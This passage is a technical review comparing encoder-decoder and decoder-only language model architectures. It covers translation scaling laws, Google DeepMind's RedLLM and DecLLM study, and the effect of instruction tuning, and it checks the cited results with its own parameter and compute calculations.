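The BigScience team later applied multitask fine-tuning to BLOOM, the setting in which its own study had favoured encoder-decoders. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) did the same with mT5, a multilingual version of T5 with 13 billion parameters. With English prompts, the fine-tuned mT5 beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM by 81.4 to 72.5 on a test of cause and effect and by 70.5 to 60.1 on resolving pronouns. They were level on choosing story endings, and BLOOM won by 53.0 to 48.2 on judging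 whether one sentence follows from another. The test was not matched, because mT5 had trained on 1 trillion tokens and BLOOM on 366 billion. BLOOM therefore had only about two tokens per parameter, where the Chinchilla results recommend about 20, so its weaker results may be due as much to too little text as to its architecture.

Yi Tay, a lead author of UL2, argues in *What happened to BERT & T5?* (2024) that BERT-style encoders disappeared because researchers wanted one model for all tasks, and an encoder needs a separate output layer for each. T5 did not have that problem. Its weakness, in his view, was its training objective, span corruption, which computes a loss on few tokens for the compute it uses and leaves the model awkward to prompt with examples. He thinks span corruption works best as a supplement to ordinary language modelling.

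Tay also points to practical drawbacks. An encoder-decoder typically reserves a fixed number of positions for the input and another for the output, so short inputs waste compute on padding. Prefix decoders avoid this but are harder to serve efficiently. A causal model can store and reuse its results for the earlier parts of a conversation, because later text doesn't change them. If the model reads the whole conversation bidirectionally, each new message changes the representation of everything before it, so the model has to recompute its earlier results. Tay believes that bidirectional attention helps small models a lot and is optional for large ones, though he calls the evidence mostly anecdotal.

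Zhang and colleagues attribute the shift to decoder-only models mainly to GPT's success. They offer no historical evidence for this, but it fits with Tay's account and BigScience's choice. In 2020, GPT-3 made prompting without fine-tuning a standard way to use and test a language model, and causal decoders were strongest when used this way. The 2019 T5 comparison had not tested prompting.

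## Machine translation: a gap that narrows with model size

Researchers first measured how encoder-decoder models scale on machine translation. Each training example divides naturally into an input (the source sentence) and an output (its translation). Training without a loss on the source sentence does little harm here, because users only need the translation. The translation studies therefore show what bidirectional attention and a second stack contribute when that disadvantage is mostly absent. However, the main comparison of architectures matches models by parameter count, not training compute.

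### A scaling law with two model sizes

Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained 95 encoder-decoder models at Google on about 2.2 billion pairs of English and German sentences. In some models they kept one stack at six layers and varied the other from 2 to 64, and in others they grew both together. Total size alone did not predict the loss, because adding parameters to the decoder helped more than adding them to the encoder. They therefore gave each stack its own term:

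L(N_e, N_d) = α × (R_e/N_e)^(p_e) × (R_d/N_d)^(p_d) + L_∞

N_e and N_d are the encoder and decoder parameter counts, excluding the vocabulary tables. R_e and R_d are the same counts for a reference model with six layers in each stack (126 and 151 million). L_∞ is the floor on the loss, and α is how far the reference model's loss is above it. The exponents p_e and p_d set how quickly the loss falls as each stack grows. The researchers fitted this law to the models in which only one stack varied. It explained 99.8 percent of the variation in loss among models in which both stacks grew, including some much larger than those used in the fit.

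The two terms multiply, whereas the size and data terms in the Chinchilla formula add. Doubling the decoder therefore removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor, whatever the size of the encoder. Taken literally, the formula implies that a big enough decoder could make up for a tiny encoder, which is unlikely to hold far outside the tested range.

The law also gives the best way to divide a fixed number of parameters, B. The loss is lowest when a small addition to either stack would help equally, which happens when p_e/N_e = p_d/N_d. This gives

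N_e = B × p_e/(p_e + p_d) and N_d = B × p_d/(p_e + p_d)

The decoder's exponent was larger on every test set, so the decoder should get more than half of the parameters, but the exact split matters little. Suppose the exponents are 0.2 for the encoder and 0.3 for the decoder. The best split then gives 40 percent of the parameters to the encoder and 60 percent to the decoder. A 45–55 split increases the part of the loss above the floor by only 0.3 percent, while an 80–20 split increases it by 21 percent. When the encoder and decoder have equal depth, the decoder has about 55 percent of the parameters because it also contains cross-attention, and Ghorbani and colleagues found that this split performed almost the same as the optimal one.

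This rule is for a fixed number of parameters. In translation it also works for a fixed amount of compute, since source and target sentences are about equally long. If inputs are much longer than outputs, each encoder parameter takes more compute to train than each decoder parameter. Combining the law with the two-stack estimate of training FLOPs gives N_e × D_in / (N_d × D_out) = p_e/p_d, so each stack's share of the compute is proportional to its exponent. With the same exponents, if a task's inputs were ten times as long as its outputs, the encoder would need to be ten times smaller relative to the decoder than in translation.

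Engineers often do the opposite and pair a deep encoder with a shallow decoder. The encoder processes the whole source at once, but the decoder runs again for every token it writes, so a shallow decoder makes translation faster. This pairing may also improve translation quality, since at the same loss, models with larger encoders scored higher on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference. The team could not tell whether this came from the architecture or from the search procedure that picks the output, because they had tuned the search only for the reference model.

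How much a larger model helped also depended on how the test set was made. When the source was original text and the target was a human translation, a model 2.5 times larger than the reference model brought the loss within 0.05 of the floor on every test set. When the target was the original text and the source was the translation, this took a model about 11 times larger than the reference. On the first kind of test, BLEU began to fall beyond a certain model size while the loss kept improving, so a lower loss does not always mean a better translation.

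Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) extended this work in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* to models that each translate two language pairs, with a small check on three. They trained over 200 encoder-decoders with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, scaling the encoder and decoder together, and varied how much of the training data came from each pair. Varying this share changed the multiplier in the scaling law but left the exponent and the floor about the same.

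Reducing a language's share of the training data has a similar effect to using a smaller model. When translating from English, a model trained half on German does roughly as well on German as a German-only model half its size. Models translating into English did better than this pattern predicts. This may be because they have only one output language, or because languages can share an encoder more easily than a decoder. Pairing German with French worked no better than pairing it with Chinese.

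The split of parameters between encoder and decoder doesn't seem to affect how quickly a model improves with more data. In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained five encoder-decoders, ranging from 2 encoder and 6 decoder layers to 28 encoder and 6 decoder layers, on between 500,000 and 512 million sentence pairs. The same scaling exponent fitted all five, and only the constant for model capacity differed.

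### Uneven splits outside translation

Evidence from other fields does not point to one best split between encoder and decoder. *Investigation of Scaling Laws for Encoder-Decoder Protein Language Models* (2026) covers more than 90 models of protein sequences, with 100 million to 5 billion parameters and 8 to 64 billion training tokens. Models with an uneven split, such as "5-of-6", could learn faster, but in some settings their training became unstable enough to cancel the gain. The study also found that mixture-of-experts models consistently scaled more efficiently than dense ones.

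*Yeti* (2026) describes a model that turns a protein's three-dimensional structure into discrete tokens and then reconstructs the structure from them. When 16 layers were divided between the encoder and decoder, an even split worked best. Twelve encoder layers and four decoder layers came close, but four encoder layers and twelve decoder layers did not. The researchers argue that whatever the encoder misses is lost when its output becomes discrete tokens, so the decoder cannot recover it. A translation decoder can attend to the encoder's full output, so a weak encoder may reduce quality less in translation.

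On general text, *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) tests an encoder that shortens a passage sixteenfold before passing it to a decoder. Enlarging the decoder from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters lowered the loss much more than enlarging the encoder from 0.6 billion to 4 billion, although results on downstream tasks were mixed. This is weak evidence about how to divide parameters in a model trained from scratch, because both parts came from existing pretrained models and a larger decoder predicts text better even without an encoder. An encoder and decoder of roughly equal size look like the safest default, at least when inputs and outputs have similar lengths.

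### Five designs on the same translation data

None of these studies shows whether a translator needs a separate encoder. *Examining Scaling and Transfer of Language Model Architectures for Machine Translation* (2022), by Zhang, Ghorbani and colleagues, compared an encoder-decoder with four single-stack designs. Biao Zhang also led the 2025 comparison on general text. For single language pairs, the researchers used 41 million English–French sentence pairs, 26 million English–Chinese pairs and 2 billion web-sourced English–German pairs. The encoder-decoders had 1 to 26 layers in each stack. The researchers gave the single-stack models the same number of parameters by adding layers or tripling the width of the feed-forward networks.

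They also trained every design, at about 412 million parameters, on OPUS-100, a dataset of 100 languages. The table shows average BLEU for the deeper versions of the single-stack models. Each row differs from the one above in one design choice. "Unseen pairs" are language pairs that were not in the training data, and the last column shows how often the output for those pairs was in the right language.

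| Design | Change from the row above | From English | Into English | Unseen pairs | Right language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | – | 29.2 | 33.1 | 4.8 | 24% |
| Prefix decoder, final-layer source | One stack processes both sentences | 28.8 | 32.5 | 6.6 | 39% |
| Prefix decoder | Target attends to the source at the same layer | 28.8 | 32.4 | 8.0 | 41% |
| Causal decoder, target loss | Source has causal attention | 28.3 | 31.4 | 7.3 | 40% |
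| Causal decoder, both losses | Source tokens also enter the loss | 21.7 | 24.7 | 4.1 | 26% |

For language pairs seen in training, merging the two stacks lowers the score by about half a point, and causal attention to the source lowers it by another half to one point. Scoring the source tokens as well causes the largest drop, between six and seven points. This drop is greatest for languages with little data, where the resulting model falls about 13 points behind the encoder-decoder.

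Zhang, Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the source uses up capacity the model needs for translating, even though the extra loss gives it many more predictions to learn from. This fits the results, but the size of the drop may also depend on how they trained the model. *Language Models Are Good Translators* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2021) had reported encouraging results on unseen language pairs with a causal model also trained to predict the source. That study used a special optimization method for the source loss, sampled the data differently and left out distant languages.

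The prefix decoders do better on unseen language pairs largely because they write in the right language more often. In separate tests on unseen pairs among English, German, French and Chinese, the encoder-decoder usually still had better perplexity, meaning that it assigned higher probabilities to the correct translations.

### What it means for the gap to narrow

In small models, design made a large difference. The better models read the source bidirectionally, used the source's final-layer representation, had more layers rather than wider ones, and were not trained to predict the source. Most differences shrank as the models grew. Prefix decoders and encoder-decoders reached similar losses, and the causal decoder trained to predict only the target was somewhat behind. The causal decoder also trained to predict the source remained clearly worse. The pattern was similar on the 2 billion web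 sentence pairs, so a shortage of data does not fully explain it, although overfitting did help narrow the gap on English–Chinese.

These results compare losses at equal parameter counts, and a shrinking loss gap does not show that the compute multiple or the parameter multiple is falling. The gap can close even if the weaker design always needs, say, twice as many parameters to reach the same loss.

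Matching by parameters also favours the single-stack models. At 412 million parameters, the encoder-decoder has 14 layers in each stack, while a single stack of the same width needs about 33. Each token passes through every layer of the single stack but only one of the encoder-decoder's two stacks, so by the estimate used for T5, the single-stack model takes about twice as much compute to train. The T5 comparison instead matched compute and let the parameters differ. When Zhang, Ghorbani and colleagues plotted loss against FLOPs, the encoder-decoder was more efficient than every single-stack design, though this advantage also narrowed with scale. For translation, the evidence at equal compute favours the encoder-decoder more than the near-tie in BLEU suggests.

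### Scaling laws for decoder-only translators

Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task*, went on to test larger decoder-only models. They trained six, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 471 million sentence pairs in eight European languages. Most of the data was general text and the rest financial. The models used causal attention and scored only the output side, much like the fourth design in the table. (HRM-Text, a later language model, also trains only on the answer.)

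A power law in model size fitted all six models well, but when the researchers fitted it to only the five smaller ones, it could not predict the loss of the largest. The Chinchilla formula, which also includes the amount of data, did better because leaving out the largest model barely changed its curve, though it also predicted poorly when they removed more models. One possible reason is that the two largest models had a maximum learning rate one-tenth that of the others, because training was unstable at the higher rate. Porian and colleagues showed that a change like this can bend the scaling curve of ordinary language models.

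A curve fitted to one language pair or subject also gave a poor estimate for another, even when the two curves had the same general shape. The models had a lower loss translating from English into German than into French, although the data contained nearly twice as many English–French pairs. General text was the hardest to translate despite making up most of the training data, and a type of standardised investor document was the easiest.

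In training, almost every source sentence followed an end-of-sentence marker from the previous pair. Without this marker at test time, the 410-million-parameter model scored 40.9 BLEU, below the 45.1 of a 160-million-parameter model given the marker. Small formatting differences like this could easily hide the half-point differences in the comparison of five designs.

Caillaut and colleagues showed that a decoder-only model can translate well for its size. On general text, their 410-million-parameter model scored 33.6 BLEU, against 30.4 for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the two tied on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. The researchers trained no encoder-decoders, so their results can't show which architecture is better.

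Machine translation has since moved towards large language models. According to Caillaut and colleagues, 16 of the 17 teams in the 2023 competition at WMT, the main machine translation conference, used encoder-decoders. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the leading systems for English–Swedish include Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. These models differ from traditional translation systems in size and training data as well as architecture, so their success is weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

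### From sentence pairs to general text

The translation results are mainly useful for separating the effect of the attention mask from that of a separate encoder. When all the models are trained to predict only the target text, bidirectional attention to the source improves translation quality, and a separate encoder adds little beyond that at equal size. T5's experiments with prefix language modelling gave a similar result on language-understanding tasks.

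The harm from scoring the source is much less likely to carry over to general text. A translation test doesn't measure how well a model predicts the source, which is also in a different language from the output. General text has no natural boundary between input and output. If a researcher cuts a web page in half, both halves are the same kind of text, and learning to predict the first helps the model predict the second, so leaving the first half unscored could waste useful training signal.

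Gaps between architectures may also close more slowly on general text. Bansal and colleagues found that when data is the bottleneck, translation loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.285, compared with about 0.1 for general language modelling in earlier work. At those rates, ten times as much data cuts the loss by 48 percent in translation but by only 21 percent on general text. A difference that disappears within the range of a translation study could therefore persist on general text at much larger budgets.

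In 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared the architectures on general text and found that the decoder-only models made better use of pretraining compute, the opposite of the translation result. One possible reason is that their encoder-decoder models were scored on only half of each passage.

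## RedLLM and DecLLM: pretraining from 150 million to 8 billion parameters

In a 2025 comparison on general text, Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained five sizes each of an encoder-decoder model, RedLLM, and a decoder-only model, DecLLM. They trained RedLLM with prefix language modelling and DecLLM with causal language modelling, so the results cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training objective.

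Both families trained on RedPajama V1, an open reproduction of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA models. Each run lasted 400,000 steps of 2,048 passages, each 2,048 tokens long, for a total of 1.68 trillion raw tokens (the paper rounds this to 1.6 trillion), or about 1.6 passes through the dataset. RedLLM's encoder took the first half of each passage as input and its decoder learned to predict the second half, so 0.84 trillion tokens counted toward RedLLM's training loss. The largest runs used up to 256 of Google's TPU v5p chips for up to a month.

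T5 and its relatives use older components than current decoder-only models, so the team gave RedLLM the same modern components as DecLLM. These include rotary position embedding, which rotates the vectors used in attention by an angle that depends on each token's position, so that attention depends on the distance between tokens. In RedLLM, the decoder's positions continue from the encoder's. The input takes up the first 1,024 positions and the first output token has position 1,025, so cross-attention can use the distance from each output token back to each input token.

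RedLLM was less stable in training than DecLLM. Attention scores come from multiplying a "query" vector for one token with a "key" vector for another, and very large scores can destabilize training. Both families rescale these vectors so that their entries have an average square of 1. With 128 entries per vector, this keeps every score between −11.3 and 11.3 (the square root of 128). This was enough to stabilize DecLLM, but RedLLM also needed its attention output rescaled. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that more work on the design or objective could improve both families.

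They measured perplexity on 79,000 documents from RedPajama's seven sources and on Paloma, a separate collection that covers more than 500 domains. The models had to predict the second half of each passage from the first. RedLLM trained on exactly this task, while half of DecLLM's training predictions were for earlier positions, so the test format favours RedLLM if it favours either family.

### How large the models are and what they cost

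The size labels are approximate, but we can calculate the actual sizes from the published dimensions. Let d be the length of each token's vector. An attention step has four d × d matrices, or 4d² parameters. Both families use SwiGLU feed-forward layers, which have three weight matrices instead of the original Transformer's two, as *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) explains. Each matrix here is d × 4d, so the three add 12d². An ordinary layer therefore has 16d² parameters, and a RedLLM decoder layer has 20d² because cross-attention adds another 4d².

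The 8B DecLLM has 32 layers with a total of 512d² parameters. The 8B RedLLM has 14 encoder layers and 14 decoder layers, with a total of 14 × 16d² + 14 × 20d² = 504d² parameters. With d = 4,096, DecLLM has 8.59 billion parameters and RedLLM has 8.46 billion. The following table gives the same calculation for all five sizes, excluding the parameters in each model's vocabulary table.

| Label | d | DecLLM layers | RedLLM layers | DecLLM parameters | RedLLM parameters | DecLLM compute (10^21 FLOPs) | RedLLM compute (10^21 FLOPs) |
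|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 1,024 | 8 | 3 + 3 | 0.134 billion | 0.113 billion | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 1B | 2,048 | 16 | 7 + 7 | 1.07 billion | 1.06 billion | 10.8 | 5.3 |
| 2B | 2,560 | 20 | 9 + 9 | 2.10 billion | 2.12 billion | 21.1 | 10.7 |
| 4B | 3,072 | 24 | 10 + 10 | 3.62 billion | 3.40 billion | 36.5 | 17.1 |
| 8B | 4,096 | 32 | 14 + 14 | 8.59 billion | 8.46 billion | 86.5 | 42.6 |

The compute columns use the 6ND rule for DecLLM and the two-stack version for RedLLM. They omit the output layer and the comparisons between tokens in attention, which would add about 5 percent to the compute of each 8B model and more than a third to that of each 150M model. The pairs are well matched at 1B, 2B and 8B, but RedLLM is 16 percent smaller at 150M and 6 percent smaller at 4B.

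Each RedLLM takes about half as much compute to train on the same text as the DecLLM with the same label. Zhang and colleagues also timed both families on two TPU chips and found that RedLLM processed more training examples per second, and its advantage grew with model size.

### Final perplexity: a gap by size, a near-tie by compute

At equal parameter counts, the finished DecLLM models had lower perplexity than the RedLLM models by a consistent margin. The difference nearly disappeared when models were compared at equal training FLOPs. For example, the 8B RedLLM reached about the same perplexity as the 4B DecLLM with about 17 percent more training compute, by the figures above. The two architectures had similar scaling exponents for both parameters and FLOPs, on both test sets.

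The near-tie by compute depends on matching the models as T5 and BigScience did, with about twice the parameters for the encoder-decoder. The models were also trained on far more text than the compute-optimal 20 or so tokens per parameter. The 8B DecLLM was trained on 195 tokens per parameter and the 150M DecLLM on about 12,500.

With that much text, adding parameters helps more than adding scored tokens. Under the Chinchilla formula with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, going from the 4B to the 8B DecLLM at 1.68 trillion tokens lowers the predicted loss by about 0.06 nats, while halving the number of scored tokens raises it by only 0.02. An encoder-decoder that gives up scored tokens for more parameters should therefore do relatively well here. A near-tie after very long training is useful to a laboratory that wants small models that take little compute to run, but it doesn't show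 which family reaches the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute.

### The compute-optimal frontier

To answer that question, Zhang and colleagues also measured perplexity at checkpoints saved during training. They plotted it against the compute used so far, fitted the Chinchilla formula to each family, and drew isoFLOP curves at three budgets. The paper draws three conclusions from the result:

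- RedLLM has a slight edge when compute is low.
- DecLLM's advantage becomes dominant as compute grows.
- The quality gap is not that substantial and narrows as compute grows.

The last two seem to conflict. If RedLLM starts ahead and ends behind, the frontiers cross, and the gap must widen after the crossing before it can narrow.

All three statements can still be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that both families approach the same floor, that the loss above it falls with compute C as C^(−0.17) for the encoder-decoder and C^(−0.19) for the decoder-only model, and that the two curves cross at 10^19 FLOPs, where both are 0.7 nats above the floor. The decoder-only model is then ahead by 0.028 nats at 10^21 FLOPs and by 0.025 at 10^23. The gap in loss narrows slightly over that range, while the compute multiple, meaning how many times more compute the encoder-decoder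 needs to match the decoder-only model's loss, rises from 1.7 to 3.0.

Perplexity makes the narrowing look even stronger, because a constant loss gap becomes a smaller perplexity gap as models improve. A loss gap of 0.05 nats is a perplexity gap of about 1.0 when the better model has a perplexity of 20, and about 0.5 when it has a perplexity of 10.

Zhang and colleagues give no compute multiple for the frontier, so we can't tell from the narrowing gap whether RedLLM would eventually catch up. "Dominant" may refer to how consistently DecLLM wins rather than by how much. The largest RedLLM run used about 4.3 × 10^22 FLOPs and the largest DecLLM run used twice that. Any claim about RedLLM above its largest run depends on extrapolating the fitted curve.

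### What the intermediate checkpoints can show

A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is usually worse than a model whose training was planned to end at that step. Training normally ends with a low learning rate, which brings the loss down, and a run planned for 400,000 steps still has a high learning rate after 40,000. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model is noticeably worse when its schedule is over 25 percent longer than its training run. In their analysis of training curves, they trained every model size with four schedule lengths, and every point they used for the frontier came from the last 15 percent of a run.

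Zhang and colleagues trained all their models with the same schedule, in which the learning rate rises for 2,000 steps and then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. If 20 tokens per parameter is roughly right for this data, the 8B DecLLM reaches its compute-optimal point after about 41,000 steps, a tenth of the way through training, when the learning rate is still at 98 percent of its peak. The 150M DecLLM reaches it after about 640 steps, before the warm-up ends. Much of the frontier therefore comes from models that a proper schedule would have improved.

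The problem affects the two families differently. A RedLLM step takes about half as much compute as a DecLLM step at the same size, so at equal compute RedLLM has taken about twice as many steps and is further along its schedule. At the lowest budgets, it is further through the warm-up or already past it. The extra parameter updates probably also help early in training, when batches of 4.2 million tokens are larger than a small model needs. These effects could produce RedLLM's slight edge at low compute even if its architecture has no advantage.

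The bias still favours RedLLM at high budgets. At about 4.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the 8B RedLLM has finished its schedule, while the 8B DecLLM is only halfway through and its learning rate is still about 55 percent of the peak. DecLLM leads most of the frontier despite this disadvantage, so its lead at larger budgets is more credible than RedLLM's lead at small ones. The Chinchilla formula is also least reliable at small budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it fitted their data worse below 10^21 FLOPs than above.

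The slopes are less reliable than the ranking. With only five model sizes, one badly tuned size can change the slope of a fitted curve. Zhang and colleagues used the same peak learning rate and batch size throughout, and Porian and colleagues showed that tuning these for each size changes the scaling exponents of decoder-only models. RedLLM is also less stable than DecLLM, so it may need different settings. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that DecLLM is ahead between roughly 10^21 and 4 × 10^22 FLOPs, but weak evidence about the trend beyond that.

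### Does RedLLM lose because it scores fewer tokens?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that DecLLM scales better because causal language modelling makes more efficient use of training tokens. DecLLM does learn from predicting every token, while RedLLM predicts only half of them. But RedLLM also uses half as much compute on each passage, so at equal compute the two models learn from the same number of predictions.

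The 8B pair shows this most clearly. The published dimensions give these training costs for one passage of 2,048 tokens:

DecLLM: 6 × 512d² × 2,048

RedLLM: 6 × (224d² × 1,024 + 280d² × 1,024) = 6 × 504d² × 1,024

DecLLM's compute yields 2,048 scored tokens and RedLLM's yields 1,024. Dividing each model's compute by its number of scored tokens gives 3,072d² FLOPs per scored token for DecLLM and 3,024d² for RedLLM, or 5.15 × 10^10 and 5.07 × 10^10, a difference of less than 2 percent. The next table compares the finished 8B RedLLM with three DecLLM models that could count as its equal.

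| Model | Parameters | Raw tokens | Scored tokens | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedLLM 8B, finished | 8.46 billion | 1.68 trillion | 0.84 trillion | 4.3 × 10^22 |
| DecLLM 8B, halfway | 8.59 billion | 0.84 trillion | 0.84 trillion | 4.3 × 10^22 |
| DecLLM 8B, finished | 8.59 billion | 1.68 trillion | 1.68 trillion | 8.6 × 10^22 |
| DecLLM 4B, finished | 3.62 billion | 1.68 trillion | 1.68 trillion | 3.6 × 10^22 |

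At equal size and compute, as in the first two rows, both models have learned from the same number of predictions, and RedLLM has read twice as much text. All of RedLLM's predictions are in the half of the passage that the perplexity test covers, compared with half of DecLLM's. So a shortage of training predictions per FLOP cannot by itself explain why RedLLM falls behind on the compute-optimal frontier.

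A single-stack model trained with prefix language modelling gets fewer prediction targets for its compute, because it spends full compute on tokens that it never has to predict. UL2's prefix decoder had this problem and did clearly worse than the causal one. An encoder-decoder avoids most of that waste by sending the input through only one of its stacks.

When the two families are matched by size and text, as in the first and third rows, RedLLM has fewer scored tokens, but this probably explains only part of the gap. The 8B RedLLM has about the same perplexity as the 4B DecLLM, whose loss was estimated earlier to be 0.06 nats higher than the 8B DecLLM's. Halving the scored tokens should raise the loss by only 0.02 nats, about a third of that difference. The estimate is crude because the constants come from other data and two "comparable" perplexities may still differ by a few percent.

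DecLLM has a clear advantage in raw-token efficiency because it gets twice as many predictions from the same text. The paper's suggestion is therefore right if good text is the scarce resource. Repetition may also have hurt RedLLM a little late in training. One pass through RedPajama is about a trillion tokens. At the halfway point the 8B DecLLM had not yet repeated any text, while the finished RedLLM had seen about 0.6 trillion tokens twice. Repetition can't explain a deficit at smaller budgets, where neither model had repeated any text.

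### Other possible reasons for the deficit

One candidate is how an encoder-decoder divides its compute. In the 8B RedLLM, an input token passes through the encoder's 224d² parameters and the 28d² in the decoder that prepare the encoder's output for cross-attention. An output token passes through the decoder's remaining 252d². Every token therefore passes through 252d² parameters, about half of the 512d² in DecLLM.

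In ordinary text, the words just before a given word are often the most useful for predicting it. Zhang and colleagues found that decoder self-attention in both families concentrates on nearby tokens. For most predictions in RedLLM, those nearby tokens are in the decoder, where they pass through 14 layers, compared with 32 in DecLLM. The encoder uses the other half of RedLLM's training compute to process text that may be a thousand tokens away.

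This would also fit the translation results, where the encoder-decoder was the most efficient design at equal compute. A translator needs the source sentence for nearly every word it writes, so the compute used to read the source is useful. When a web page is cut at an arbitrary point, a given word in the second half is often only loosely related to the first half. No experiment in the study tests this explanation directly. Moving the split point or giving the decoder more of the layers would, but RedLLM's split is always in the middle, and its encoder and decoder always have the same number of layers.

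The objective could matter for reasons other than the number of predictions. DecLLM is trained to predict tokens after both short and long contexts, and this variety may also improve its predictions after long contexts. RedLLM's encoder learns only indirectly, from the decoder's errors. The study includes neither a decoder-only model trained with RedLLM's objective nor an encoder-decoder also trained to predict the first half of each passage, so its results don't separate these effects from those of the architecture.

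Prefix language modelling may not be the best objective for an encoder-decoder. In *T5Gemma 2*, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) converted Google's decoder-only Gemma 3 models into encoder-decoders and compared several ways of continuing their training. Two of these trained the model on a stronger model's predictions, one using prefix language modelling and the other the UL2 mixture. With 1 billion parameters in each stack, prefix language modelling scored 38.8 on a set of benchmarks and UL2 scored 40.2. With 270 million in each, the scores were 30.1 and 30.5. The gains are small and come from models that had already been pretrained as decoder-only, but they suggest that a different objective could have narrowed RedLLM's deficit somewhat.

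### Answering questions before instruction tuning

The researchers also tested the pretrained models on 13 tasks, including common-sense questions, school mathematics, general knowledge and translation. In the zero-shot test, a model got only the question, and in the few-shot test it also got worked examples, usually five. The table shows average scores. For most tasks, the score is the percentage of correct answers.

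| Test | Model | 150M | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | RedLLM | 18.1 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 20.0 |
| Zero-shot | DecLLM | 21.1 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 31.1 |
| Few-shot | RedLLM | 26.5 | 27.8 | 30.9 | 30.0 | 35.1 |
| Few-shot | DecLLM | 26.2 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 43.4 |

Here the gap between the two families grows with model size. In the zero-shot test, RedLLM barely improves from the smallest model to the largest, and it trails DecLLM by 3 points at 150M and 11 points at 8B. In the few-shot test, the two are level at 150M, and DecLLM leads by 8 points at 8B. RedLLM's few-shot score drops slightly between 2B and 4B. Size doesn't explain the drop, because the 4B RedLLM, though somewhat undersized, still has 60 percent more parameters than the 2B one.

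Matching the models by compute reduces the gap but doesn't remove it. With about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOPs each, the 2B RedLLM scored 30.9 few-shot and the 1B DecLLM scored 32.8. The 8B RedLLM used slightly more compute than the 4B DecLLM and had similar perplexity, but it scored 35.1 against 38.8 few-shot and 20.0 against 28.1 zero-shot. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to how well models from different families respond to a prompt.

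Zhang and colleagues suspect that RedLLM's low scores come from zero-shot prompts that did not suit it rather than from a lack of ability. They also think DecLLM has an advantage because its pretraining objective is closer to the way zero-shot tests work. The BigScience study had found a similar pattern in models before fine-tuning. RedLLM improves a lot after instruction tuning, which supports the view that much of the problem is getting the model to use what it has learned.

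Short prompts might partly explain RedLLM's weak zero-shot scores. Its encoder always received 1,024 tokens in pretraining, and a question without examples is usually much shorter. Adding examples makes the input more like the training data, and RedLLM does much better with them. However, shortening the encoder's input to a single token hurt perplexity much less in larger models. The zero-shot scores don't recover with model size in this way, so short inputs are unlikely to be the main cause.

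### Texts longer than the training passages

RedLLM does better than DecLLM on texts much longer than its 2,048-token training passages. DecLLM's perplexity stays fairly stable up to 4,096 tokens and then climbs steeply, fastest in the largest models. RedLLM's rises more smoothly at every size, though it is often worse than DecLLM's below about 4,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues looked for a cause in eight documents, each with 512 input tokens and 7,680 output tokens. In both families, tokens later in the sequence attended less to their nearest neighbours, and this "locality decay" was stronger in DecLLM. RedLLM's cross-attention stayed on much the same subset of input tokens throughout, which may help it retain distant information. The researchers leave the underlying reason open.

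T5Gemma 2 shows a similar strength on much longer texts. After the conversion, it was trained on inputs of at most 16,000 tokens. On the 128,000-token version of RULER, a long-context benchmark, the model with 4 billion parameters in each stack still scored 57.6, against 51.7 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. On MRCR, another long-context benchmark, the scores were 39.8 and 37.8. This is weaker evidence about architecture than the RedLLM result, because T5Gemma 2 had about twice as many parameters as Gemma 3, was trained on a further 2 trillion tokens, and started from a Gemma 3 model that could already handle texts of this length.

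## RedLLM, DecLLM and T5Gemma after instruction tuning

RedLLM scores lower than DecLLM after pretraining, but instruction tuning closes most of the gap. Zhang and colleagues tuned both families on FLAN, a collection of more than 1,800 tasks written as prompts with answers. Each run took 190,000 steps of 1,024 examples, about 195 million in total. Each example had up to 2,048 tokens of input and 512 of output. The loss covered only the answers in both families, so the training objective was the same at this stage, although the different pretraining objectives still affected the models.

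The table gives average scores on the 13 test tasks before and after tuning. The bidirectional DecLLM is a control that differs from the ordinary DecLLM only during tuning.

| Test | Model | 150M | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | RedLLM | 18.1 → 31.2 | 18.8 → 48.6 | 19.4 → 50.2 | 19.4 → 55.6 | 20.0 → 59.7 |
| Zero-shot | DecLLM | 21.1 → 30.0 | 24.4 → 43.7 | 26.3 → 53.8 | 28.1 → 54.6 | 31.1 → 58.3 |
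| Zero-shot | DecLLM, bidirectional | 33.7 | 50.1 | 56.2 | 58.1 | 63.0 |
| Few-shot | RedLLM | 26.5 → 31.2 | 27.8 → 47.3 | 30.9 → 51.3 | 30.0 → 56.4 | 35.1 → 61.3 |
| Few-shot | DecLLM | 26.2 → 30.1 | 32.8 → 41.6 | 35.3 → 51.8 | 38.8 → 57.2 | 43.4 → 59.0 |
| Few-shot | DecLLM, bidirectional | 31.5 | 48.1 | 56.5 | 56.0 | 62.5 |

Instruction tuning takes the 8B RedLLM from 11 points behind DecLLM in the zero-shot test to 1.4 points ahead. RedLLM also leads at 150M, 1B and 4B, but DecLLM leads by 3.7 points at 2B. The few-shot results are similarly mixed. Neither family gains a consistent advantage as the models grow, and the scores rise unevenly. DecLLM gains 10 points between 1B and 2B and less than one between 2B and 4B, while RedLLM gains 1.6 and then 5.4. With only one score per size, a lead of a point or two means little, so the two families are about level at equal size.

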